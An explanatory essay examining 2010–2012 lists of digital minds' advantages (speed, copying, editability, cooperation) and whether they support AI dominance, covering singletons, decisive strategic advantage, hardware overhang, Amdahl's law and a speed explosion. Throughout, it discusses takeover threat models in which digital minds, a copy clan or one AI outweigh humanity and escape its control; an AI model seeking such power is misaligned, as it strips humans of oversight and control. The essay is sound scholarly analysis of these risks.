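# Lists of digital minds' advantages, 2010 to 2012, and whether they support AI dominance

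## Digital minds, emulations and singletons: terms and setting

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Between 2010 and 2012, when no such mind existed, Kaj Sotala, and then Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, listed advantages that digital minds would have over humans. Digital minds could think faster, move to bigger hardware, edit themselves, copy themselves and cooperate more easily. These lists give reasons to expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become very powerful, but they do not settle who would hold the power. It might pass to AIs in general or to a single AI. Writers on the subject have sometimes used the same words for both outcomes, so the terms need some care.

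### Minds that run on computers

The definition of a digital mind comes from Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). A digital mind can be compared to a song stored as a file. The song is separate from the phone that plays it, so its owner can move it to a better phone, play it at double speed, or send a copy to a friend.

Sotala's definition covers two different things. An emulation, which most writers of the time called an upload, is a software copy of a particular human brain that reproduces how that brain thinks and behaves. The economist Robin Hanson described how to make one in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay for the magazine *Extropy*. In his account, scientists first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, well enough to predict how each unit changes as it interacts with its neighbours. They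 then take one real brain apart and record every unit, its internal state and its connections. A computer that runs the complete model should respond to inputs much as the original brain did, even if nobody understands how the brain works on any larger scale. Hanson compares this to "porting" software, which a programmer can do without understanding the program.

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is designed rather than copied from a particular human. Its designers may use any algorithm that works, and the result may have little resemblance to a human psyche. "General" means that it can learn many kinds of task, unlike a pocket calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. An AGI could learn one job and then a very different one, as a new employee might learn the accounts and be running the warehouse a few months later.

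The difference matters for the lists because one kind of digital mind may lack an advantage that the other has. Engineers can design an AGI to be easy to understand and modify, and to never get bored. An emulation starts with human moods and self-interest, and its neurons may be too tangled for anyone to understand.

Sotala compares digital minds with people by their optimization power, which is an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals, including whatever it gains from resources and allies. This is broader than intelligence, which he defines, following the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For example, a person of average intelligence with money, a good lawyer and many loyal friends has more optimization power than a brilliant recluse, and will usually get a building permit sooner. Sotala warns that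 if digital minds come to have more optimization power than humanity, and their goals are very different from humanity's, most humans are likely to consider the consequences very bad. Both conditions have to hold, and the lists of advantages concern only the first.

The last basic term is takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The faster the takeoff, the less warning others have. A very fast takeoff is called "hard", and one confined to a single project is called "local". A takeoff can be hard without being local, or local without being hard, since a whole industry might improve very quickly together, or one laboratory might slowly pull away from the rest. Sotala thought that arguments over hard takeoff had drawn too much attention. A rise over years or decades also seemed dangerous to him, because digital minds might stay weak for a long time until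 a breakthrough in hardware or software suddenly made them much stronger.

A hardware overhang exists if, when people first build digital minds, there is already more computing power than those minds need to run. This could make a takeoff harder, because the number of digital minds can then jump without anyone building more computers.

### One firm, many firms, one winner

Three claims about advantage are easy to confuse, but an example can distinguish them. Suppose a small town has forty bakeries, all with the same old ovens, and new bakers begin to arrive with ovens that work twice as fast. Each new bakery bakes more bread per hour than any old one. This corresponds to an individual advantage, a respect in which one digital mind outperforms one human.

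The newcomers may still supply only a small share of the town's bread. If there are three of them, they bake as much as six old shops, and there are forty old shops. The old bakers may also own the mill and sit on the council that grants licences. The newcomers have a group advantage only if they are numerous, rich or well connected enough to outweigh all the old firms combined. For AI, a group advantage means that digital minds together have more optimization power than humanity.

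Even if they do, no single baker owns the town. The fast oven puts each new bakery ahead of the old shops but not ahead of the other new bakeries, which have the same oven. To take the whole trade, a bakery needs something the other newcomers lack. It might have an even better oven, or it might persuade the others to merge with it. It might also have opened a year earlier and used the time well. For an AI project, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival is called its lead. Single-system dominance is the outcome in which one AI system, or one set of copies acting as a unit, overpowers all rivals, including other AIs.

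Copying makes it harder to tell whether a group is "acting as a unit". A copy clan, which is a set of identical or nearly identical AI copies that share goals, may behave as one competitor, like thirty shops with a single owner. The researcher Carl Shulman used "superorganism" for a more closely bound group of related emulations, whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In Sotala's account of the idea, an emulation might accept its own deletion as long as other copies of it survive. But common origin does not guarantee shared goals or loyalty. Hanson expected that some families of copies would be very loyal, while others "might fight constantly". A thousand copies may therefore count as one contender for power or as a thousand.

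Humans could also lose without anyone else winning outright. The new bakeries might undercut one another until none of them makes a profit, and the old shops would still close. So even a good argument against single-system dominance doesn't show that people will stay in charge. Sotala describes the crucial risk as digital minds possibly coming to outweigh humanity "as a group", which is a claim at the second level and doesn't require one AI to defeat the others.

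### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term, "singleton", for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" (Bostrom 2005, *What is a Singleton?*). He defines this agency as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

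This definition doesn't mention machines, and Bostrom's first examples are a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine could also be a singleton if no other entity were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. So could an emulation that someone had enhanced until it dominated the world. A singleton doesn't need a government in the ordinary sense. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, or if one self-enforcing moral code spread everywhere, Bostrom would count the result as an agency in a broad sense. A singleton may also contain many independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal state does.

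A world government therefore counts as a singleton, provided that it is the highest authority. A government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and Bostrom thought this useful enough that a good type of singleton might be desirable. A bad one would be worse than a bad state, since no neighbour could overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants.

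Bostrom also proposed the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and judged it more likely true than not. Part of his evidence is the long growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. Because his definition of a singleton is so broad, we can learn very little about AI from this trend. Someone could accept the historical argument and expect the singleton to be a federation of human governments. Bostrom mentions AI, along with molecular nanotechnology, as a breakthrough that could give one agency a decisive lead, but that is one route among several.

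In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this kind of superiority a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The advantage is an ability, while a singleton is a way the world is organized. An agent might have the advantage and decline to use it, and a world republic formed by treaty would be a singleton even if none of its members had ever had the advantage.

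The definition sets a high bar, as an online reading group found when applying it to history. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader proposed the United States just after the Manhattan Project, arguing that, without scruples, it could have used a few atomic bombs on Soviet cities and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing some cities would not have crippled it. Grace found the scenario plausible but pointed out that a small group inside the American project would have struggled to do the same. Her point also applies to AI, where the agent in question may be a program, the company that runs it, or the state that can use military force against the company.

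The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since the victor might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

Older texts use a phrase that resembles Bostrom's later term but has a different meaning. Sotala wrote in 2012 that a breakthrough in hardware could give digital minds "a decisive advantage". He meant an advantage over humanity, with which the minds in his example had until then been on a roughly equal footing. In February 2013 the philosopher John Danaher reconstructed Sotala's case as the "Decisive Advantage Thesis" in a post on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). This thesis also compares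 AIs with "us humans". Danaher used it to support the premise that any AI above human level would probably be vastly more powerful than people. He found the case reasonably strong but incomplete, because someone still had to show that the advantages were of the right kind to bring about doom or runaway self-improvement. Neither Sotala nor Danaher argued in these texts that one AI would beat the rest, which is what Bostrom's term would suggest.

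The meaning of "optimization power" also shifted. In Bostrom's book, according to the reading group's post *Superintelligence 6*, it means the effort that goes into making an AI more intelligent, whether from people or from the AI itself. Sotala uses it to mean an agent's own power to get what it wants.

### The setting

Much of this work came from people connected with the Singularity Institute, a small organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", a process in which machines good at designing machines design still better ones. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) admit in the institute's statement of aims, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that it was "too small" to do all the research it thought necessary. It hoped to get others started through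 papers, a Visiting Fellows programme and annual conferences called Singularity Summits.

The statement already contains parts of the later lists. It describes software as the likely bottleneck for powerful AI, and concludes that by the time the software arrives, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies at high speed. It also switches between AIs as a group and a single AI without noting the change. In one passage superintelligent AIs take the energy that humans need to live, while in another "the first AI" with humanlike research ability might race ahead before anyone has adequate safety measures.

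The same few people were involved in much of this work. Salamon co-wrote the 2010 statement and, with Muehlhauser, the 2012 chapter. Sotala, at the University of Helsinki, was a research associate of the institute and thanked Salamon for comments on his article, which appeared in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. The chapter went to a Springer volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, and while it was under peer review Muehlhauser asked readers of the discussion site LessWrong for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*. The 2011 web essay *Plenty of room above us* presented a popular version of the case, calling the human level "a minor pit stop" on the way to what physics allows. Agreement among these texts is weak evidence for their shared claims, because the writers read and corrected one another's work.

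They also drew on the same earlier work. They took from Hanson the idea of trained workers whom anyone with the money could copy. Sotala relied heavily on a chapter by the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for the ideas of optimization power and of a mind that improves its own ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky (2007) circulated the chapter in draft before it appeared in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. That year Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about whether a single AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson, who had done as much as anyone to make copyable minds a subject of study, expected growth to spread across many competitors. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

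No one knew how soon any of this would matter. Sotala reports a survey at a 2009 conference on AGI in which the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that a machine would be able to pass the third grade by 2030. At a 2011 conference, the median date was 2050 for a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence and 2150 for a 90 per cent chance.

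## What the lists of 2010 to 2012 contain

The lists cover what digital minds could do once they existed, because nobody could say when such minds would arrive. Sotala presented a short conference paper on the subject in 2010 and expanded it into a journal article in 2012. Section 3.1 of Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter contains their own list and cites Sotala's article. The lists overlap heavily but serve different purposes, and Sotala was noticeably more cautious in his article than in his conference paper.

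### Sotala's first list

Writers on the future of AI often used the word "superintelligence", meaning a general intelligence vastly greater than a human's, without saying how a machine might reach that level. In *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, Sotala (2010) described some possible routes and tried to estimate from them how much people should worry. Sotala, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, presented the paper at the eighth European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. Its main text is about four pages long.

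Sotala thought a greater intelligence was worrying mainly because humans would find it hard to anticipate and control. He also included advantages that have little to do with intelligence, such as being in many places at once, because they too might make an AI hard to control. He put faster thought and a larger working memory under hardware, and better algorithms and freedom from human errors of reasoning under "self-improvement and architectural advantages". Copying, and the quick exchange of information among copies, went under the loose heading "other advantages from software". The last heading, human handicaps, covered only people's habit of imagining every mind as a human one.

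Sotala wrote that if researchers simulated a brain and then worked out the more efficient algorithms behind it, they might suddenly have AI systems that could think 25 years' worth of thoughts in about eight seconds. He also wrote that an AI able to visualize 10,000 dimensions might have thoughts that humans cannot have. He concluded that an AI "can become close to impossible for humanity to effectively control".

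Sotala's four-page paper supports little more than the claim that humans could lose control. It describes ways this might happen but gives no probability for any of them. Sotala admitted that the first AIs might have worse limitations than people and need much time and effort to improve. He also found it hard to estimate how much bandwidth a coordinated group of copies would need.

Sotala's paper also includes only one AI, with no rivals. It proposes "an entire society of agents working in perfect coordination" in place of a lone genius pitted against the rest of humanity, but every member of that society is a copy of the same AI. In the bakery town, this would be one newcomer opening many shops while nobody else buys the new oven.

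### The journal article

Sotala began the 2012 article with Zack M. Davis, who later withdrew. Sotala put a draft online for comments, and the response was mixed. One reader complained that the draft lacked substance, and another found the ideas for improving emulations unimaginative. The published article includes some of what readers asked for. For instance, Sotala had cut a passage on the "codic cortex", an imagined sense that would let a mind perceive computer code as directly as people perceive colours. A reader raised the same idea, and the published article discusses it.

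The complaint about substance was partly fair. Sotala covers twelve advantages in about fourteen pages, mostly by reporting what other people had written, and he estimates the size of few of them. But he set out to write a survey, and as a survey the article is much fuller than the conference paper.

Sotala's question is also clearer. He asks what could lead digital minds to accumulate more optimization power than humans, and he calls any factor that helps them do so an advantage and any factor that hinders them a disadvantage. He surveys only the advantages, so readers can't work out from the article whether they outweigh the disadvantages. He mentions disadvantages in passing, as when he warns that a mind able to edit its own motives might "wirehead", which means altering itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not.

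Several claims became weaker between 2010 and 2012. In the earlier paper, Sotala argued that because the brain works in parallel, "general intelligence does parallelize well", so an AI could make good use of many processors at once. By 2012 he inferred only that general intelligence must involve some highly parallel algorithms, and he added a formula showing that a huge increase in computing power may bring a modest increase in speed. He also dropped the figure of 25 years in eight seconds and instead pointed out that a mind only 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year.

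The other big change is the attention to emulations, which the 2010 abstract mentions briefly and the 2012 article treats throughout as one of two kinds of digital mind. They complicate the case for AI dominance, because an emulation may be hard to edit and may cooperate with its copies no better than people cooperate now. In that case, Sotala says, the ability to copy itself might even be a disadvantage, since the copies would compete with one another and drive down their own wages. His conclusion changed accordingly. He had written that AI could become nearly impossible to control, but he now called the extent to which digital minds could realize their advantages "an open question".

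### The chapter's list

Muehlhauser and Salamon's list had a separate origin. In January 2011, Salamon and Bostrom published *The Intelligence Explosion*, an extended abstract for the Springer volume with nearly the same title as the later chapter. They gave four reasons why AI might improve rapidly after reaching human level. Software can run at high speed, people can copy it, they can edit and test it precisely, and an AI that is better at AI design than its makers can improve its own ability to design AI. The list did not yet include rationality or cooperation among copies.

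The abstract was about the speed of economic growth. Salamon and Bostrom noted that in early prehistory humanity took around a million years to add enough productive capacity to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and by the time they were writing, ninety minutes. They conceded that this history doesn't show that AI will speed up growth again. It shows only that the present pace is not a law of nature, so the argument that AI would speed up growth depended on the four reasons.

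Muehlhauser later took over as Salamon's co-author. In *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion* (2011), which he posted in November as lukeprog, he explained that they wanted one brief article they could hand to people. They often had to compress a whole field into a paragraph or a sentence, with two to eight well-chosen citations, and one paragraph sometimes took days. So they began posting pieces of the draft for comment. Sotala noticed that one piece overlapped a lot with his own article and asked whether they might cite it. A preprint of the chapter was online by the end of March 2012.

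The list is one step in an argument from human-level AI to superintelligence. It is needed to answer an obvious objection that the two had raised in an early draft: the world already contained seven billion human-level minds, so one more should hardly matter. They answered that a human-level digital mind would differ from another person because it could move to faster hardware, multiply, and share what it learned. Section 3.1 of the finished chapter lists seven such differences, which match Sotala's categories fairly well.

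| Sotala's category (2012) | Sotala's advantages | Closest items in the chapter | What appears in only one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster serial thinking; more parallel power and memory | Computational resources; communication speed; serial depth | Chapter: the speed of signals inside a mind; long chains of steps as an advantage of their own |
| Self-improvement | Better algorithms; new mental modules; adjustable motivation | Editability | Sotala: new mental modules, including new senses |
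| Co-operation | Copyability; perfect co-operation; better communication; transfer of skills | Duplicability; goal coordination | Sotala: fewer misunderstandings between minds |
| Human handicaps | Freedom from faulty shortcuts in reasoning, from human-centred assumptions and from socially convenient beliefs | Rationality | Sotala: the trouble humans have in predicting non-human minds |

The chapter's "communication speed" and Sotala's "superior communication" have similar names but are different advantages. Communication speed is how fast signals travel within a single mind, which in human nerve fibres is at most 75 metres per second, while superior communication is between minds. Some of the other items match only loosely. Sotala treats the transfer of skills as a separate advantage, while Muehlhauser and Salamon include it in duplicability, since a copied mind keeps its skills. Recursive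 self-improvement, the feedback loop in which a mind improves its ability to improve itself, belongs to Sotala's self-improvement category and was one of the four reasons in the abstract. It isn't among the chapter's seven items because Muehlhauser and Salamon discuss it separately.

In comments on Muehlhauser's post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, readers doubted that copies would do so well at research, since they might all overlook the same ideas or duplicate one another's work. Another commenter proposed an eighth advantage, self-transparency. An AI could save snapshots of its own state and replay them to find out how it made a mistake. People cannot do this because their memories keep little beyond the results of their thinking.

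Another objection was to the draft's definition of "intelligence" as optimization power divided by the resources used. One reader pointed out that, taken literally, this means an AI could never become more intelligent by adding hardware, although extra hardware is arguably its strongest advantage over people. The reader suggested counting only resources outside the mind, such as money, and treating a bigger processor as part of the mind. Another commenter thought the draft could avoid the problem by saying that AIs might acquire more optimization power instead of more intelligence. Sotala's article doesn't have this problem, because he asked about optimization power from the start.

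### Hardware growth and modifiability

Sotala finds that nearly every advantage on his list depends on how fast hardware improves and how easily someone can modify a mind.

Greater processing power depends entirely on hardware. Better hardware also greatly strengthens the advantages of copying, communication, designing new mental modules and correcting biases. Sotala concludes that the faster hardware advances, the steeper the takeoff will be. Slow software progress doesn't make this safer, because it leaves time for a hardware overhang to build up.

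Modifiability is harder to forecast. Sotala names six advantages that depend on it to some degree: parallel power, freedom from bias, new mental modules, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills. He could have added better algorithms and adjustable motivation, since a mind that nobody can safely edit would gain little from either.

He gives two reasons why minds might be hard to edit. The first comes from the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who argued in 2007 that it may be impossible to calculate a whole mind's behaviour from the behaviour of its parts. If so, a mind couldn't predict what a change to its own code would do. It could still try many similar designs and keep the ones that worked, but this would be slower. The second comes from a 2010 paper that Salamon co-wrote on whether intelligence is intelligible. There might be a compact theory of intelligence,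 like the theory of relativity, or intelligence might be an assortment of separate tricks that engineers would have to improve one at a time. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in the same year that self-improvement might also slow down because an AI may find the easiest improvements first and then face diminishing returns.

This affects how much a list's length strengthens the argument. One reader of the chapter's early draft suggested saying that a few of the factors would be enough, in case critics thought the argument needed every one. That advice is sensible if the factors are independent, because some could then fail without weakening the others. But Sotala's advantages are linked. If minds prove hard to modify, most of the self-improvement and co-operative advantages shrink together. Speed and copying would largely survive, because they need only enough hardware.

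### What the authors say about who gains power

Sotala's main warning is about digital minds as a group, and he is fairly careful about what such a group could do. In a passage on copyable workers, he follows Hanson in expecting each worker to be poor while the workers together control a great deal of wealth. He adds that whether they could use that wealth would depend on their ability to co-operate. If they could co-operate, or if a single AGI had made all the copies, they might pool their resources and control "a large fraction of the wealth in the world". This is as close as he comes to describing a dominant copy clan, and it still allows for others to own the rest of the wealth.

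Sotala also considers whether existing institutions would keep power. The AI researcher Joscha Bach had argued in 2010 that companies, governments and churches are already intelligent agents stronger than any individual, and that AGI would give them more power of the same kind. Sotala replied that organizations compete poorly with digital minds. Organizations can hire more people but can't make them think faster, they lose efficiency as they grow, and small interest groups inside them can hijack their goals. These are real weaknesses, but here Sotala assumes that organizations would compete against digital minds rather than own them. He says himself that an AGI owned by a company could accumulate property for its owner, and the company would then have a digital mind's advantages too.

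Only one sentence of the article mentions rival powers. Sotala writes that "coalitions could initially form, keeping each other in check", until something upset the balance. He doesn't say who would belong to these coalitions, what might upset the balance, or whether one coalition would then defeat the rest.

The sentence is part of his complaint about the attention paid to hard takeoff, which he did not think impossible. He called it a "conservative" assumption, meaning that people should prepare for a takeoff lasting weeks or hours because it would leave them the least time to do so. But he thought a balance of power that held for years and then failed would also be dangerous, and that people debating takeoff speed could easily overlook it.

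Muehlhauser and Salamon make a larger claim about humanity and a smaller one about rivals. In their chapter they say, as Salamon and Bostrom did in the earlier abstract, that AI could come to surpass the capabilities of humanity as a whole. In that abstract, Salamon and Bostrom wrote about "artificially intelligent systems" and expected a large population of fast AIs to do the work of self-improvement. A few paragraphs later, when describing the danger, they wrote about "the first powerfully self-improving AI" and what a single powerful optimizer would do to the world. Their four reasons for rapid progress do not explain the change from a population to a single AI.

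Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter mentions that the race to build AI might be "winner take all". They present this as an incentive that could bring AI sooner, not as a conclusion drawn from the seven advantages. Governments and companies that expect the first builder to win everything have a reason to hurry, even if that expectation is wrong. Muehlhauser and Salamon expressly decline to comment on whether an intelligence explosion would end in a singleton or in several superintelligences. The question had been on their agenda in November 2011, when lukeprog listed "unipolar and multipolar" scenarios, meaning those with one centre of power and those with several, among some two dozen topics that a rigorous overview would have to cover.

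## Faster thinking and scalable hardware

Hardware advantages are the easiest for a digital mind's builders to provide. The owner of an emulation could move it to a faster computer without understanding any of its neurons, while nobody can give a person a faster brain. Three such advantages, each with its own limits, appear close together in the lists: thinking the same thoughts faster, carrying out longer chains of steps, and having a larger mind.

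### Speed, depth and size

If a chess player with five minutes left to choose a move could think twice as fast, they would get ten minutes' worth of thinking. A player who could carry out longer chains of steps could follow one line of play further before losing track of the pieces, and a player with a larger mind could consider more lines at once.

Speed alone doesn't let a mind reach any thought that a slower mind couldn't reach with more time. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, therefore doesn't count a mind as more intelligent just because it runs faster. Speed still helps when there is a deadline or a competitor, and Sotala expected it to matter most for urgent decisions.

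Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter gives a physical reason to expect large gains in speed. Signals travel along human nerve fibres at 75 metres per second or less, while electrical signals travel along a wire at roughly 200 million metres per second, nearly three million times faster. A digital mind as big as a warehouse could also have shorter delays between its parts than a human brain has. A nerve signal needs at least two thousandths of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres long, but an electrical signal crosses a 100-metre warehouse in half a millionth of a second. A digital mind would not think three million times faster than a human, though, because a computer also needs time to calculate and to fetch data from memory.

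Serial depth is the number of steps a mind can carry out in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Muehlhauser and Salamon put the brain's limit at about 100 steps for any rapid computation. A neuron takes a few thousandths of a second to respond, so in the half-second a person needs to recognize a face, a signal can pass through only about a hundred neurons in a row. The brain compensates by using a huge number of neurons at once. People can carry out longer sequences, as in long division, but slowly and usually on paper. A computer can reliably carry out billions of steps per second.

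Language models offer some recent evidence that longer chains of sequential work help. A typical model does a fixed amount of sequential work for each piece of text it produces, so its developers can lengthen the chain by training it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. AI companies added this "reasoning" feature in late 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that scores on an index combining many tests of ability have risen faster since then. The companies also made other changes over the same period, so we can't tell from the index how much of the gain came from longer chains.

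### How much faster, and at what price

Sotala's early figure of 25 years of thought in about eight seconds implies a mind running 100 million times faster than a person. It seems to come from comparing two estimates. A detailed emulation of a brain would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), but Sotala also cited an estimate that the brain carries out only about 10¹¹ operations per second. Algorithms that efficient could run on the computer needed for the emulation. With 10¹⁹ FLOPS, near the bottom of the emulation range, that computer would have 100 million times the power the algorithms require.

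The result depends heavily on the estimates used. Sotala's later article gives figures of 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ FLOPS for the computing power an AGI would need, along with one author's view that the computers of 2007 were already fast enough. Sotala admits that some of his sources use a different unit, which can't be reliably converted. With 10¹⁴ instead of 10¹¹, the same computer would need about two hours for the 25 years of thought.

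We can now check the cost estimates against real prices. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2008 that the computing power to run an emulation in real time would cost $1 million sometime between 2019 and 2044. Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, provides about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At that price, 10¹⁸ operations per second, the least that an emulation might need, cost about $40 million. These are also 8-bit operations, which are less precise and cheaper than the ones scientists normally use for simulations. At Horinger's prices, the early end of the forecast was much too optimistic. If an emulation needs 10²⁵ operations per second, running one would take more than 60,000 such data centres.

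Sotala thought that even a 10 per cent speed advantage, which gives a mind an extra month a year, would let it outcompete any other with equal skills and resources. But a slower rival with better information or a bigger laboratory could still win. Extra speed also shortens only the thinking, and many projects involve long waits. If a biologist spends half of a two-year project thinking and the other half waiting for cells to grow, an infinitely fast thinker would still need a year.

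### What extra processors can do

The same limit applies inside a computer. Most new computing power comes as more processors working side by side ("in parallel"), and some work has to happen in sequence. Sotala uses Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967, to show the effect:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the fraction of the work that processors can share, measured by how long it takes on one processor, and n is the number of processors. Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours and 95 of those hours can be shared, so that f = 0.95. A thousand processors finish the shared part in 0.095 hours, but the rest still takes five hours. The total is 5.095 hours, a speedup of about 19.6.

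| Processors | Hours to finish | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.095 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0001 | 20.0 |

The speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 20 here. The first hundred processors provide most of the benefit, and the next 999,900 add very little. Suppose the surplus computing power came as 100 million processors, each just able to run the mind at human speed, and 5 per cent of the mind's work had to happen in sequence. The 25 years of thought would then take 15 months rather than eight seconds.

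Nobody knows the right value of f for a mind. The highly parallel algorithms that Sotala inferred from the brain mostly help a computer do many things at once, but an emulation must still calculate each moment before the next. Suppose the software advances in steps of a ten-thousandth of a second of brain time, and the computer needs at least a millionth of a second to calculate each step and pass the results between processors. The emulation can then run at most 100 times faster than a person, and adding processors won't make it faster.

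Sotala also gives the standard reply to Amdahl, which the computer scientist John Gustafson made in 1988. People with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems, and mainly the parallel part of a problem grows. If the same thousand processors work for the full 100 hours, they spend five hours on the sequential part and do 95,000 hours' worth of parallel work in the other 95. One processor would have needed 95,005 hours, so the speedup is about 950. A weather service makes this kind of gain when it uses a new computer to produce a more detailed forecast in the same time as before.

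Amdahl's limit applies when a mind has to answer a fixed question as soon as possible, while Gustafson's law applies, to the mind's benefit, when it has a fixed time to find the best answer it can. Sotala suggests that extra parallel power could act like a larger working memory, letting a mind pursue more trains of thought and consider more factors.

However, solving a problem 950 times bigger may not be 950 times more valuable. If a chess program considers 30 possible moves at each turn, searching one turn further ahead takes 30 times the work, so 950 times the work extends the search by only about two turns.

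### Brain size as evidence

The lists also cite brain size as evidence that a larger mind would be more intelligent. Muehlhauser and Salamon cite a correlation of about 0.35 between brain size and IQ in humans. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so brain size accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. Even that share may not be an effect of brain size, since good childhood nutrition, for instance, might increase both brain size and IQ.

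Sotala adds that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence in rats and across species. The cross-species comparison he cites covers only non-human primates, and the pattern doesn't hold for all animals, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. In his 2010 paper, he had also mentioned research suggesting that more intelligent people use fewer neural resources on a given task. Better organization would explain that finding at least as well as more hardware would.

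Stronger correlations in animals would still be weak evidence about machines. Human brains differ only modestly in size, while the lists consider computers that could be thousands of times larger than the minimum. A growing brain also forms the connections it needs to use its extra cells, whereas a program may have no way to use extra processors. Muehlhauser and Salamon concede that the algorithms would have to change before a mind could usefully scale up.

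AI systems now provide better evidence. Companies have built more capable models by training them with more computing power, and Epoch AI says that more capacity at a single site makes this easier. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But a company normally has to train a new model to get a larger one. Moving an old model to a bigger data centre lets the company run it faster, give it more time on each problem or run more copies, but doesn't make the model larger. The warehouse-sized mind described in the lists would therefore be more like a new model than an expanded version of an old one.

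### Hardware overhang and the speed explosion

A hardware overhang can arise only if hardware is ready before software, and it can grow for as long as the software lags behind. Suppose a mind needs a $1 million computer today and the price of computing power halves every two years. If the software takes another ten years, a computer of that power will cost about $31,000. A project with $1 million could then give its first mind 32 times the power it needs. Chalmers thought in 2010 that hardware would probably be ready first, since he considered software the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI.

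In 2026 there is little spare hardware for software to use. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

Much more efficient software could still create an overhang, because the owners of chips could switch them from other work to running it. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so many chips could be switched. But a company with a better program would have to outbid the current users or persuade the owners. This would take time and money, and other people would probably notice.

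Digital minds might also speed up hardware development. In a "speed explosion", fast minds design faster computers, move onto them, and design the next generation in less time. Chalmers traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a short 1996 version by Yudkowsky, who later stopped endorsing it. If each doubling of speed takes two years of work as the designers experience it, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The total never reaches four years. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years.

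The laws of physics rule out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, but they still allow very high speeds. Sotala cites a calculation that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could in principle carry out 10⁴⁰ operations per second. The time it takes to build the computers, which he also mentions, is a much more immediate obstacle.

Even a moderate building time prevents an explosion in speed. Suppose that half of the first two-year cycle goes to design and half to building, and that only the design work gets faster. The first cycle takes two years, the next 18 months and the next 15, but no cycle takes less than a year. Ten doublings take about 12 years instead of four. This is still faster than the 20 years that designers who never sped up would need, but speed settles into doubling about once a year.

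At Horinger, for example, crews began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building started operating in June 2025. According to Epoch AI, buildings there have taken an average of about two years to go from the start of the outer structure to nearly full operation. A designer who thought a thousand times faster than a person would experience that wait as 2,000 years. Fast minds might invent quicker ways to build, and they could improve their own software while they waited. But to restore the original explosion, they would need to speed up factories and construction sites as much as thought.

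The world's total computing power has grown very quickly in recent years, but the speed explosion requires individual minds to think faster. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, has grown faster. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold increase in raw computing power. These figures measure how much work the world's chips can do together, not how fast any one mind can think. By Amdahl's law, a large increase in total computing power can bring only a small increase in the speed of a single mind.

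### Hardware and rivals

Hardware gives digital minds a lasting advantage over people, who cannot upgrade their brains. It gives one digital mind much less of an advantage over another, because a rival's owner with enough money can buy the same chips.

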